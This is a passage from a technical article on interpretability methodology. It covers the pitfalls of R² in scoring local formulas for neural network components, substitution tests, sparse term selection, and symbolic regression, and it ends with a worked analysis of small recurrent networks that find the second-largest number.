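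R² is a ratio, so it doesn't measure the absolute size of the errors. If both inputs range only from −0.1 to 0.1, the best formula is x1 + 0.067. Its errors are a tenth as large as before, but the output also varies a tenth as much, so R² is still 0.857.

### Splitting a region can lower the average

Suppose we divide the square along the line x1 + x2 = 0, where h1 switches, and fit a new formula to each half.

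| Region | Best formula | Mean squared error | Variance of z | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | x1 + 2/3 | 1/18 | 7/18 | 0.857 |
| x1 + x2 above 0 | 1.25·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 0.5 | 1/24 | 1/3 | 0.875 |
| x1 + x2 below 0 | 0.75·x1 − 0.25·x2 + 0.5 | 1/24 | 2/9 | 0.8125 |

The error fell by a quarter in both halves, yet their average R² is 0.844, lower than the single formula's score. This is because R² divides the error by the output's variance, which is smaller on average within the halves. The network's output averages 1 in the first half and 1/3 in the second, and this difference accounts for 2/18 of the total variance of 7/18. Measuring each half separately removes that part, leaving an average variance of 5/18. Even with its errors unchanged, the single formula scores only 0.833 and 0.75 when we compute its R² on each half separately.

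Pooled R² avoids this problem. It is one minus the mean squared error divided by the target's variance, with both computed over all regions together. For the two halves, that gives 1 − (1/24)/(7/18) = 0.893, which correctly shows an improvement. The R² values given earlier for merged regions were also pooled.

Averaging R² scores is common in work on LIME and its variants. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, compute R² on altered copies of each input and average the scores over the data set. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) uses the same kind of average. This is a fair way to compare two kinds of surrogate on the same neighborhoods, because the denominators match, but a poor way to decide how large the neighborhoods should be.

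Pooled R² has its own weakness, because it rewards the division into regions as well as the formulas. Describing each of the toy network's four cells by its average output gives a pooled R² of 0.571, although these constants explain none of the variation inside the cells. The effect can be larger in real networks. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, sorted the internal activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M, into thousands of clusters and replaced each activation with the center of its cluster. These constants explained 72% to 87% of the variance. An analyst should therefore compare formulas with constants on the same regions. For the two halves of the toy square, the pooled R² is 0.286 with constants and 0.893 with the formulas.

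### Regions where the target hardly varies

In the left-hand cell of the toy network, z is always 0, so its variance is 0 and R² is undefined, even for the exact formula. By default, the *r2_score* function in Python's scikit-learn library instead returns 1 if the formula is perfect on such a region and 0 if it is not. With this default, using the constant 0.001 for the left-hand cell and the exact formulas for the other three would lower the average R² from 1 to 0.75, although no error would exceed 0.001.

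A target that varies only slightly causes a milder version of the same problem. In *LAMP*, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to classify texts, state a probability for each, and give a weight to each of five reasons. They then changed the weights slightly and asked for a new probability, about 50 times per text, and fitted linear formulas to predict the probability from the weights.

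The average R² was between 0.16 and 0.42, depending on the model and the data set. In all twelve combinations of model and data set, it was lower for confident answers, those with a probability near 0 or 1, than for the others. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on film reviews, R² was 0.26 for confident answers and 0.58 for the others.

Chen and colleagues attribute the low R² to flatness, since a confident model barely changes its answer when the weights change. Flatness alone would not lower R², because a straight line with a gentle slope can still fit perfectly. R² falls when the slope shrinks and other variation, such as randomness in the model's answers, stays the same. For example, if the other variation has a standard deviation of 0.05, reducing the linear part's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.02 lowers R² from 0.8 to 0.14, although the formula's errors stay the same size.

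They also applied a statistical test of linearity, and 466 of the 529 formulas passed. That is consistent with their explanation, but about 50 noisy answers per formula may be too few for the test to detect a curve.

Formulas with similar R² can differ widely in accuracy. To measure prediction error, the researchers rewrote the texts and used the formulas to predict the model's new probabilities. For Mistral Large on hateful posts, R² was 0.20 and the mean squared error was 0.004, a typical miss of about 0.07. For Claude 3.5 Haiku on prompts that merely look harmful, R² was 0.21, but the mean squared error was 0.076, a typical miss of about 0.28. The comparison is not exact, because the R² values come from the original texts and the errors from the rewritten ones, but an 18-fold difference in squared error is hard to dismiss.

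Every R² should therefore appear with an absolute error. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) reports root-mean-square error instead of R², at six neighborhood widths. For a neural network that classifies wines, the surrogate's error rises from 0.008 in the narrowest neighborhood to 0.203 in the widest. But an error of 0.008 is impressive only if the network's output varies by much more than that, and R² would show whether it does.

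### Targets with several components

When the target is a whole layer, its output is a list of numbers, and there are several ways to compute the share of variance explained. These can give very different results.

Suppose we pass six inputs through a layer with two neurons. The layer outputs (10, 0) for two of them, (−10, 0) for another two, (0, 1) for the fifth and (0, −1) for the sixth. A formula reproduces the first neuron exactly but always gives 0 for the second.

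| Method | Calculation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Divide total squared error by total variance | 1 − 2/402 | 99.5% |
| Find the error ratio for each input, then average | 1 − (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/6 | 67% |
| Find R² for each neuron, then average | (1 + 0)/2 | 50% |

Heimersheim compared his clusters with sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of learned directions. The comparison was invalid because he had used the first method and the published autoencoder scores used the second. He prefers the first because it matches the usual definition of R², while the second gives extra weight to inputs close to the average. The third is the default in scikit-learn, which can also reproduce the first by weighting each component by its variance.

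Another mistake is to forget to subtract the average when computing the variance, which makes the denominator too large. When Heimersheim corrected this, the score for one set of 4,096 clusters fell from 0.80 to 0.72.

### What a close imitation can leave out

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate had an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions but 0.67 against the actual costs, lower than both the network (0.87) and a linear model trained directly on the costs (0.78).

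The network beat the linear model because it had learned something nonlinear. That nonlinear behavior is in the 8% of variance that the surrogate misses, so an R² of 0.92 on its own could make a reader think the surrogate had captured nearly everything important about the network.

It is less clear why the surrogate did worse than the plain linear model. If both are the best linear fits on the same data, the surrogate can do worse only by copying network errors that are linear in the inputs. These errors would account for 0.11 of the network's total error of 0.13, so a linear correction would have removed most of it. A better-trained network might not show this gap.

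Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate's R² against the network was about 0.65 both in this range and in the top 10%. However, the surrogate predicted actual prices worse than the network in the middle range and better in the top 10%. In the bottom 10%, R² fell to 0.29, which Eshbaugh takes as a sign that the network is highly nonlinear there. But R² could also be lower because the network's predictions vary less for low incomes, and R² alone isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

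### Searching for a good fit

An analyst who tries many small regions and keeps the best one will find a high R² even if the inputs are unrelated to the target. Suppose the target is random noise, and the analyst fits a one-variable formula in each of 1,000 separate regions with 20 inputs each. The average R² is about 0.05, but the highest is typically about 0.48. If the analyst can also choose among ten variables in each region, the highest is about 0.6. Larger regions are much safer, because with 200 inputs in each region and one variable, the highest R² is typically only about 0.06.

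Extra terms have a similar effect, because adding a term to a formula can never lower its R² on the data used to fit it. With 20 inputs, a formula with 19 terms and a constant will almost always fit perfectly. Chen and colleagues used five terms and about 50 answers. If the terms were meaningless, the average R² would be about 0.1, and their lowest score of 0.16 is not far above that.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis tested many small volumes of the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so it found activity that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The paper deliberately repeats this mistake on a language model with random weights and finds activations that seem to track whether a film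 review is positive.

The most important remedy is to search on one set of inputs and compute the reported R² on a separate, held-out set. If the analyst adjusts the search because of that score, the held-out set has become part of the search, and the final R² has to be computed on a third set. It also helps to decide in advance how many regions, variables and terms to try, and to report those numbers with the result.

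Shuffling the targets shows how high a score the search can produce by luck. The analyst randomly reassigns the target values to the inputs, repeats the entire search, and records the best R². *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 repetitions can be enough. If the real score is higher than all 20 shuffled scores, the p-value is 1/21, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Repeating only the final fit would not be a fair test, because choosing the region also inflated the score.

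A comparison with random regions separately tests whether the proposed boundary matters. In the toy network, dividing the square where h1 switches raises the pooled R² from 0.857 to 0.893, but dividing it at x2 = 0, where no unit switches, raises it to 0.911. The first improvement is therefore not evidence that the network's own boundary is a good place to divide the inputs.

The paper also recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights. An untrained ReLU network is piecewise linear too, so it also has exact local formulas. A high R² on the random network suggests that training was not what made the trained network easy to describe, but it does not make the trained network's formula wrong.

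### Putting the formula in place of the neuron

R² treats all errors of the same size alike, whether or not the rest of the network is sensitive to them. The substitution test measures their effect directly:

1. Run the network on held-out inputs from the formula's region and record its outputs.
2. Run it again with the formula's value in place of the neuron's, and let the later layers compute as usual.
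3. Measure how much the outputs changed.
4. Repeat with the neuron's average in place of the formula, as a baseline.

In the toy network, the best linear formula for h2 over the whole square is (x1 − x2)/2 + 1/3, with an R² of 0.75. Substituting it for h2 changes the output by a mean squared error of 1/18. If the output were h1 + 0.01·h2 instead, the formula would have the same R², but substituting it would hardly change the output.

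Suppose we also replace h1 with (x1 + x2)/2 + 1/3. The output becomes x1 + 2/3, and its mean squared error is still 1/18, because the errors of the two formulas partly cancel. In another network the errors might add up, so we need to test the formulas together as well as separately.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used this test on a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They had trained it to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For 433 of the 512 neurons in its main layer, a short formula made of sines and cosines explained over 85% of the neuron's variance. Replacing all 433 neurons with their formulas raised the network's loss (its prediction error) by only 3% and left its accuracy unchanged.

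The researchers then kept only the terms that their account of the algorithm required. These shorter formulas cannot fit the neurons any better than the full ones, yet they reduced the loss by 77%. The improvement supports their account of how the network adds, since the discarded terms seem to be mostly noise. But a network that performs better after the substitution is behaving differently from the original, so measuring fidelity requires comparing the outputs as well as the loss.

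The results are weaker in a larger model. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, adds two numbers below 100. They kept the 1% of neurons that mattered most and replaced the others with their average values. They fitted each remaining neuron's pre-activation with a formula that combines straight lines and waves. With these formulas, the model reached about 75% of the performance it had with the real pre-activations.

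The baseline affects how good such percentages look. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports "loss recovered", which is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and 0% for replacing all the activations with zeros. The average activation is a stricter baseline than zero, because when the average is far from zero, setting everything to zero can do severe damage, and a constant equal to the average might already recover much of the loss.

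A small change in the output is also weak evidence that the formula is right if using the neuron's average activation instead does equally well. The neuron may not matter on those inputs, or other parts of the network may make up for its loss.

### How an R² of 0.99 can miss what matters

Later layers can amplify a part of a neuron's signal that contributes almost nothing to its variance. Consider two neurons that take inputs from the toy network's square:

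first neuron = ReLU(10·x1 + x2 + 11)

second neuron = ReLU(10·x1 + 11)

In a network with two neurons that are always on, the first can compute 10·x1 + x2 + 11 and the second 10·x1 + 11. If the network's output is the first minus the second, it equals x2. The formula 10·x1 + 11 describes the first neuron with an R² of 100/101, or about 0.99, but substituting it for that neuron makes the output 0 for every input.

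Signals that a trained network uses in the same way can also explain very different amounts of variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to compute two properties of its input, one a simple linear function and the other highly nonlinear. It computed both perfectly on new inputs. In the layer just before the output, the linear property explained over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one only about 5%. A description of that layer could therefore omit the nonlinear property and still have an R² of about 0.95.

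The imbalance can be far greater in language models. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied. The cause is a few extremely large activations. Let w be that direction's share of the variance. The total unexplained share is then

w × (unexplained share along the direction) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share outside it)

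In Qwen-2.5-7B, a single direction accounted for about 99.9% of the variance (w ≈ 0.999), and the autoencoders reproduced it almost perfectly. They explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the autoencoders and added it back afterward. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this cut the error outside that direction by about a third, although the total R² would rise only from 0.9996 to about 0.9998. When they replaced the models' activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions, the new autoencoders did up to 44% less damage to the models' predictions than the old ones.

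## Keeping a formula to a few terms

A formula that fits well over a large region may still have hundreds of terms. REALM's lasso, for example, was meant to remove terms but left nearly all of them. To shorten a formula for a given region and target, an analyst has to find the coefficients on a list of candidate variables that minimize the mean squared error, with at most k nonzero coefficients, not counting the constant.

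The table gives the answers for the half of the toy network's square where x1 + x2 is positive.

| Terms allowed | Best formula | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 1.125·x1 + 0.625 | 0.844 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The one-term formula needs a different x1 coefficient and constant from the two-term formula to make up for the missing x2 term. Deleting 0.25·x2 without changing them would leave 1.25·x1 + 0.5, which has an R² of 0.81.

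### Three ways to choose the terms

Best-subset search fits a formula to every set of k variables and keeps the one with the lowest error. A 784-pixel image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. The problem is NP-hard, and statisticians long thought it unsolvable beyond thirty-odd variables, according to *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017).

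Modern solvers can handle hundreds or even thousands of candidate variables by using branch and bound. They create branches by forcing a variable into or out of the formula, compute a lower limit on the error of every formula a branch still allows, and abandon the branch if that limit is no lower than the error of the best formula found so far. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (Liu and Lodi, 2026) processes many branches at once on a graphics processor. This can be 10 to 100 times faster than processing them one at a time, and it still proves that no better set of variables exists.

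Greedy selection starts with no variables and repeatedly adds the one that reduces the error most, refitting all the coefficients each time. Choosing five terms from 784 pixels takes only 3,910 fits, but greedy selection can miss the best set. Suppose the candidates for the toy network's output over the whole square are x1, x2, h1 and h2. The R² is 0.857 for x1 alone and 0.44 for h1 or h2 alone, so the algorithm starts with x1. Adding h1 or h2 raises the R² only to 0.871, although h1 + h2 gives the output exactly. The algorithm finds the exact formula at the third step, when the coefficient of x1 becomes zero. Such failures may be uncommon in practice, since Hastie and colleagues found that greedy and best-subset selection performed about equally well throughout their simulations.

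The lasso replaces the limit on the number of terms with a penalty on their size. It minimizes

mean squared error + penalty × (sum of the coefficients' absolute values)

A coefficient stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero would reduce the error faster than it increases the penalty. On the half-square, a penalty above 0.5 removes both variables, a penalty between 0.056 and 0.5 keeps only x1, and a smaller one keeps both. For 500 examples and 100 variables, Hastie and colleagues' software computed the coefficients for 100 different penalties in under a hundredth of a second.

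The penalty also shrinks the coefficients that remain. With a penalty of 0.1, the lasso gives 0.9·x1 + 0.7, with an R² of 0.81. Refitting without the penalty, using only the variable the lasso chose, gives 1.125·x1 + 0.625 and restores the R² to 0.844. This two-stage procedure is called the relaxed lasso, and *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) describes it as a crucial benchmark for newer methods. Refitting doesn't change which variables were chosen, so the relaxed lasso keeps the lasso's well-known weaknesses in variable selection, as *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (2017) points out.

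In Hastie and colleagues' simulations, the lasso predicted better than best-subset selection on noisy data and worse on clean data. The relaxed lasso roughly matched the better method in each case. A network's output has no random noise, so the only "noise" is whatever the formula can't express. Hastie and colleagues call an R² of 0.86 unheard of in noisy observational data, yet a one-term formula nearly reaches it on the toy network. Good local formulas are therefore in the range where shrinkage does more harm than good, and analysts should always refit the coefficients without it. It seems sensible to use the lasso to cut hundreds of candidates to a few dozen, then run a best-subset search on those.

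### Correlated inputs make the choice arbitrary

The toy network's inputs are independent over the whole square, but in the half where x1 + x2 is positive, their correlation is −0.5 because a low value of one requires a high value of the other. The best formula using x2 alone is −0.375·x2 + 1.125, with an R² of 0.09, but in the two-term formula x2 has a coefficient of +0.25.

Both fits are correct. The first has a negative coefficient on x2, −0.375, because x2 acts as a proxy for x1, which tends to be low when x2 is high. With x1 held fixed, raising x2 leaves the network's output unchanged in the right-hand cell of this half and increases it in the top one, so reading the coefficient as the effect of x2 would get the direction wrong.

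With a stronger correlation, even the choice of variable becomes arbitrary. Suppose a third input, x3, is a copy of x1. Then 1.125·x1, 1.125·x3 and 0.5·x1 + 0.625·x3 all make the same predictions and have the same lasso penalty. If x3 is only a near copy, as neighboring pixels often are, which variable appears in the formula may depend on a few examples in the sample. Liu and Lodi warn that the lasso can give poor solutions when features are highly correlated.

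The method can be extended to collect every set of k variables that fits almost as well as the best one. If half of these sets contain x1 and the other half contain x3, the reader knows not to attach much importance to either. An analyst studying a network can also change x3 while keeping x1 fixed and see whether the output changes. This shows which variable the network uses, though the altered input may not resemble any in the data.

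### The vocabulary decides how short a formula can be

The best two-term formula in x1 and x2 has an R² of 0.875 on half of the square. If we also allow the variable m, the larger of |x1| and |x2|, the earlier two-term formula z = x1 + m describes the network exactly on the whole square, so we don't need to specify any regions.

However, rearranging the formula gives m = z − x1, so m is the network's output with its linear part removed. It contains all the nonlinear behavior but counts as one term. If the vocabulary included z itself, any network could be described in one term.

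A term count is therefore meaningless without a list of the allowed variables. Adding m, the larger of the two sizes, is reasonable because it is easy to understand and compute by hand. A new variable is also easier to justify if it appears in several formulas, as running maximums do in the recurrent networks of the next section.

### Searching over whole expressions

Symbolic regression searches for both the form of an expression and its constants. The analyst supplies the variables and a list of permitted operations, such as addition, multiplication and sine. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, apply it to parts of trained networks using a program called PySR, which imitates evolution:

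1. Start with several populations of expressions.
2. Pick a few at random, usually two, and favor the one with the better combination of accuracy and simplicity.
3. Copy the winner and change it by altering, adding or removing a part, or by swapping parts with another expression.
4. After many such rounds, simplify the expressions, tune their constants and move some between populations.
5. Keep a record of the most accurate expression found at each level of complexity.

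PySR measures complexity by counting every variable, constant and operation in the expression. By this count, x1 + max(|x1|, |x2|) has a complexity of 7 and 1.25·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 0.5 has a complexity of 9, so the exact formula is also the shorter one. This is a fairer measure than the number of terms, but the search can find the short form only if the maximum is one of the allowed operations.

The result is a frontier of error against complexity. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a network to predict the motion of particles that repel each other with a force proportional to 1/r², where r is the distance between them. The network computes a "message" for each pair of particles, and they used symbolic regression to search for a formula for one number in that message. The table shows the later part of the frontier, without constant factors and offsets. Δx and Δy are the horizontal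 and vertical separations, and m2 is the other particle's mass.

| Complexity | Formula | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Δx/r³ | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | m2·Δx/r³ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | m2·(Δx + Δy)/r³ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | m2·(Δx + 0.59·Δy)/r³ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | (m2 + 0.06)·(Δx + 0.59·Δy)/r³ | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

The score is the drop in the logarithm of the error per unit of added complexity, and PySR picks the formula with the highest score. The fourth formula has the highest score by a narrow margin. It has the correct physical form, because each component of a 1/r² force is proportional to the separation in that direction divided by r³. The last formula is more complicated but hardly more accurate.

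### Results from distilling parts of networks

Tan and colleagues looked for formulas for two numbers in the message under each of four force laws. When the message contained 100 numbers, they recovered the correct form in four of the eight cases. When training gradually reduced the message to two numbers, they recovered it in all eight, though some formulas had a stray constant or left out one direction. The success of symbolic regression therefore depended heavily on whether the network encoded the law in a few numbers or spread it over many.

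Tan and colleagues had less success with Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. They asked it arithmetic questions and fitted formulas to its answers. For addition, the best-scoring formula contained a sine and two reciprocals. The correct formula was on the frontier for addition, multiplication and temperature conversion, but another formula scored better each time. They take this as a sign that the model is mostly right but makes systematic errors. The extra terms might describe those errors or just fit a few wrong answers, and only a test on new questions could show which.

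Replacing whole layers of a language model was harder still. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 MLP layers, which are blocks of ordinary neurons. The researchers compressed each layer's 1,536 inputs to 32 numbers and its outputs to 8, then fitted a formula for each of the 8. Replacing the layer that mattered least raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.44 from a baseline of 10.79. Skipping that layer raised it by 0.57, so the formulas recovered only about a fifth of the layer's contribution. Replacing seven layers raised perplexity by 6.4, compared with 9.3 for skipping them.

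The first two layers had the worst results. In the first, compression alone raised perplexity by 90, and adding the formulas brought the increase to 107. In the second, compression alone raised it by only 5, but adding the formulas brought the increase to 1,982. Even an early layer can be hard to summarize if it has many inputs and outputs. Where the formulas did work, they were still more complex than they looked, because each of their 32 variables is a weighted sum of 1,536 activations, which makes 49,152 coefficients for the variables alone.

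Tan and colleagues also compared symbolic formulas with LIME's linear ones near individual inputs. The symbolic formulas were usually much more accurate, but some still fit poorly. Near three of five test points on California house prices, their R² was slightly negative, which is worse than predicting a constant, while LIME's was between −7 and −74. Such low values suggest that LIME fitted its formulas to a much wider neighborhood than the one used for scoring.

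Designing a network for symbolic regression gives much better results. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, trained small transformers in which each block of neurons reads only two numbers. One network learned to output the larger of the last two numbers in a sequence, a and b. The extracted program had two lines of arithmetic with eight constants, such as −2.21 and 0.88, but it simplified to

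max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

The extracted programs were right every time on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. The worst failure was a physics task about motion in a magnetic field, where the program was right only 2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues excluded tasks whose rules they couldn't express with their list of operations, so the overall success rate applies only to tasks those operations can express.

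Their programs can also contain duplicate variables. In a network that adds the last two numbers, two components both fetched the previous number, and the program gave them coefficients of 1.00 and 0.01. Larger networks had more duplication, and a lasso-style penalty on the output weights removed much of it.

### Describing neurons with words

A neuron deep in an image classifier is unlikely to have a short formula in terms of pixels. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) used everyday concepts as the variables instead. One neuron's formula might be a weight times the probability that the image contains a dog, plus another weight times the probability that it contains a pet.

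Their method combines the techniques above. A separate model that relates images to text estimates how strongly each of about 8,400 concepts is present in each image. A lasso-like fit then gives most concepts a weight of zero. A greedy search repeatedly tries the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights and adds the best one. It stops at ten concepts, or when another concept would raise the correlation with the neuron by less than 0.02 on held-out images. Finally, the method refits the weights without a penalty.

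The explanations were short, averaging between 1.5 and 7.6 concepts depending on the network. They could also reveal a neuron's less obvious roles. One neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs. Methods that use only the strongest responses would miss the response to dogs.

The fit was poor, however. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.38, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.14. The explanations scored 0.07 on a substitution test where replacing the neuron with its average scores 0 and a perfect formula scores 1. Their score was still more than three times that of earlier methods.

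The correlation was only 0.23 for the first group of layers. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that neurons in these layers are harder to describe in words, and their method also ignores where in the image something appears. Using a larger vocabulary of 20,000 common English words lowered the correlation for the last group of layers from 0.38 to 0.36.

Each concept also depends on the model that judges whether it is present. When Oikarinen and Weng used a different type of model to test the explanations, the correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.30. They attribute the drop mainly to the new model being weaker, but the original correlation also seems to have been higher because closely related models wrote and tested the explanations.

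More recent work uses short programs instead of weighted sums, particularly for attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier words to use. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) reports that programs could replace 30% to 40% of a model's heads without harming its ability to answer questions. Many other heads had no good program; the programs' attention patterns overlapped the real ones by less than 60%.

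Even when a program matches perfectly, the model may not depend on it. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaced parts of two heads in GPT-2 with programs and retrained the model until its behavior on the task was exactly right. Removing the programs together then left the model's decisions unchanged, apparently because the retrained model had another way to do the task.

### Three ReLUs that test for equality

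Sometimes a few ReLU terms have a much shorter description that a person can recognize. In a 2026 blog post, Jane Street, a trading firm, described how a student named Alex solved a puzzle it had published. The puzzle was a hand-built network of about 2,500 linear layers that takes a piece of text and almost always outputs 0. Near the end of the network, Alex found this combination:

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

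Here x is a fixed whole number stored in the network, and v is a whole number computed from the input.

| v − x | First term | Second term | Third term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −4 | 3 | 0 |

The total is 1 when v equals x and 0 for every other whole number, so the three terms can be replaced by one statement, "v equals x". This works only for whole numbers, because v − x = 0.5 gives a total of 0.5. The formula's region therefore has to include that restriction.

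The network performs this test on 16 numbers and adds the results with a bias of −15, so the output is positive only if all 16 tests succeed. The last 48 ReLUs before the output therefore reduce to a check that 16 computed numbers match 16 stored ones.

Alex spent days trying to simplify the rest of the network automatically. Merging redundant neurons reduced about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the result was still too complicated to solve. Alex then noticed that the layer widths repeated 32 times and guessed that the network computed a hash, a scrambled code that is very hard to reverse. Comparing the network's internal values with known hash functions showed that the hash was MD5. The name "MD5" was then enough to describe almost the entire network, except for a bug that produced the wrong hash for texts longer than 32 characters.

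The usual scores would not have helped here, because the formula "output = 0" has no terms and is exactly right on almost every input, but misses what the network was built to detect.

### Choosing the number of terms

The usual way to choose k, the number of terms, is to fit formulas of different lengths and compare their errors on held-out data. *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* (2026) did this by dividing the data into five parts and holding out each in turn. The best k was around 10 for a set of customer transactions and around 5 for a second data set.

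When a formula is fitted to noisy data, adding terms eventually raises the held-out error because the extra terms fit the noise. A network's output has no noise, and an analyst can generate as many inputs as needed, so the held-out error may keep falling until the formula includes every variable. The analyst therefore needs another rule for limiting the number of terms, such as choosing the shortest formula whose held-out R² is within 0.01 of the best.

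A more principled rule is to minimize description length, which is the number of bits needed to write down the formula plus the number needed to record its errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, dividing the mean squared error by some factor saves half the base-2 logarithm of that factor, in bits, for each input. On the half-square, adding x2 to the one-term formula divides the mean squared error by 1.25, which saves 0.16 bits per input. If naming the variable and writing its coefficient takes 10 bits, the second term is worth including once there are at least 63 inputs. With a million inputs, almost any term would qualify, so the analyst has to fix the number of inputs in advance. Surprise accounting, used in the next section, is a related idea.

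The count should also include the terms needed to describe the regions. The table compares six descriptions of the toy network's output over the whole square.

| Description | Terms in formulas | Terms in region rules | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 0.857 |
| Two formulas, divided at x1 + x2 = 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.893 |
| Two formulas, divided at x2 = 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.911 |
| x1 + 0.5·\|x2\| + 0.42 | 2 | 0 | 0.911 |
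| The four exact cells | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| x1 + m | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The third and fourth descriptions make identical predictions. Allowing the absolute value of x2 replaces two formulas and a rule with one formula, which reduces the total from five terms to two. Since the same behavior can be described either by dividing the inputs into regions or by adding a nonlinear variable, a fair comparison has to count the complexity that each adds.

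With images, the region rules can easily be longer than the formulas, since each wall of a cell can have a coefficient for every pixel. Sparse training can shorten both. When Chu and colleagues kept the weights non-negative and mostly zero, the number of cells containing training images of boots and bags fell from 78 to 3, while test accuracy stayed at 99.9%. For coats and pullovers, the number fell only from 23 to 18, again with almost no change in accuracy.

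## A worked case: small networks that find the second-largest number

AlgZoo, the collection of tiny trained networks that ARC released in January 2026, includes three networks of different sizes that find the second-largest number. Exact piece-by-piece analysis explains the smallest, but it is awkward for the second and hopeless for the third, for which ARC and its readers have had to use approximate formulas.

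### The task and the networks

Each network reads a sequence of numbers, one at a time, and must give the position of the second-largest. For the sequence 0.5, −0.3, 1.2, 0.8, the answer is the fourth position. The numbers are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The network is recurrent. Its hidden values, h, start at zero, and each new number x updates them:

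new h = ReLU(W·h + w·x)

W holds the recurrent weights, which connect the hidden units to each other, and w holds the input weights. The network has no biases. After the last number, it computes a score for each position as a weighted sum of the hidden values, and its output is the position with the highest score.

| Hidden units | Numbers in the sequence | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
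| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% |

Writing out the updates one after another turns the recurrent network into an ordinary one. Each time step acts as a layer that uses the same weights and takes one new input. The early steps therefore have few linear pieces, as early layers do.

After the first number, x0, each hidden value is ReLU(w·x0). The units have no biases, so they all switch at x0 = 0 and there are only two cells. After the second number, each of the 16 units in the largest network can add one boundary on each side of x0 = 0, which gives at most 2 × 17 = 34 cells. The corresponding limit for the smallest network is 2 × 3 = 6. For the largest network, the same reasoning gives limits of 4,658 cells after the third number, about 3.2 million after the fourth and about 4 × 10^31 after the tenth.

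### Ten parameters: checking every piece

ARC first simplified the two-unit network by rescaling its hidden units so that their input weights became +1 and −1. Multiplying a hidden unit's value by a positive constant doesn't change the output if the weights applied to that value are divided by the same constant. Unit A is the one with input weight +1, and unit B is the one with −1.

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one, so the network should choose the second position when x0 is greater than x1. Let Δ be the second position's score minus the first position's. Δ should be positive when x0 > x1 and negative when x0 < x1. From the signs of the weights and the rough sizes of the recurrent ones, ARC proved that every piece has the form

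Δ = a0·x0 − a1·x1

with both coefficients positive. Working through the two updates gives all six pieces.

| x0 | x1 compared with x0 | Units on at the end | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | well above | A | a0 < a1 |
| positive | near | A and B | a0 ≈ a1 |
| positive | well below | B | a0 > a1 |
| negative | well above | A | a0 > a1 |
| negative | near | A and B | a0 ≈ a1 |
| negative | well below | B | a0 < a1 |

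When only one unit is on, the network is always right. In the first row, for example, x1 > x0 > 0 and a1 > a0, so a1·x1 > a0·x0 and Δ is negative, as it should be. Similar arguments work for the other three one-unit rows.

All the errors therefore come from the two pieces where both units are on. There the coefficients agree to about 1 part in 2^11, or 2,048. The network changes its answer along the line a0·x0 = a1·x1, whose slope differs from that of the correct line, x0 = x1, by about 1/2,048. The angle between two lines with slopes this close to 1 is half the difference in slope, so the network is wrong in a wedge of about 1/4,096 of a radian on each side of the origin. The wedges add up to 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full circle of 2π. Pairs of independent normal numbers are equally likely to point in any direction, so the error rate is about

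1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000

ARC reports that the measured error rate is very close to this.

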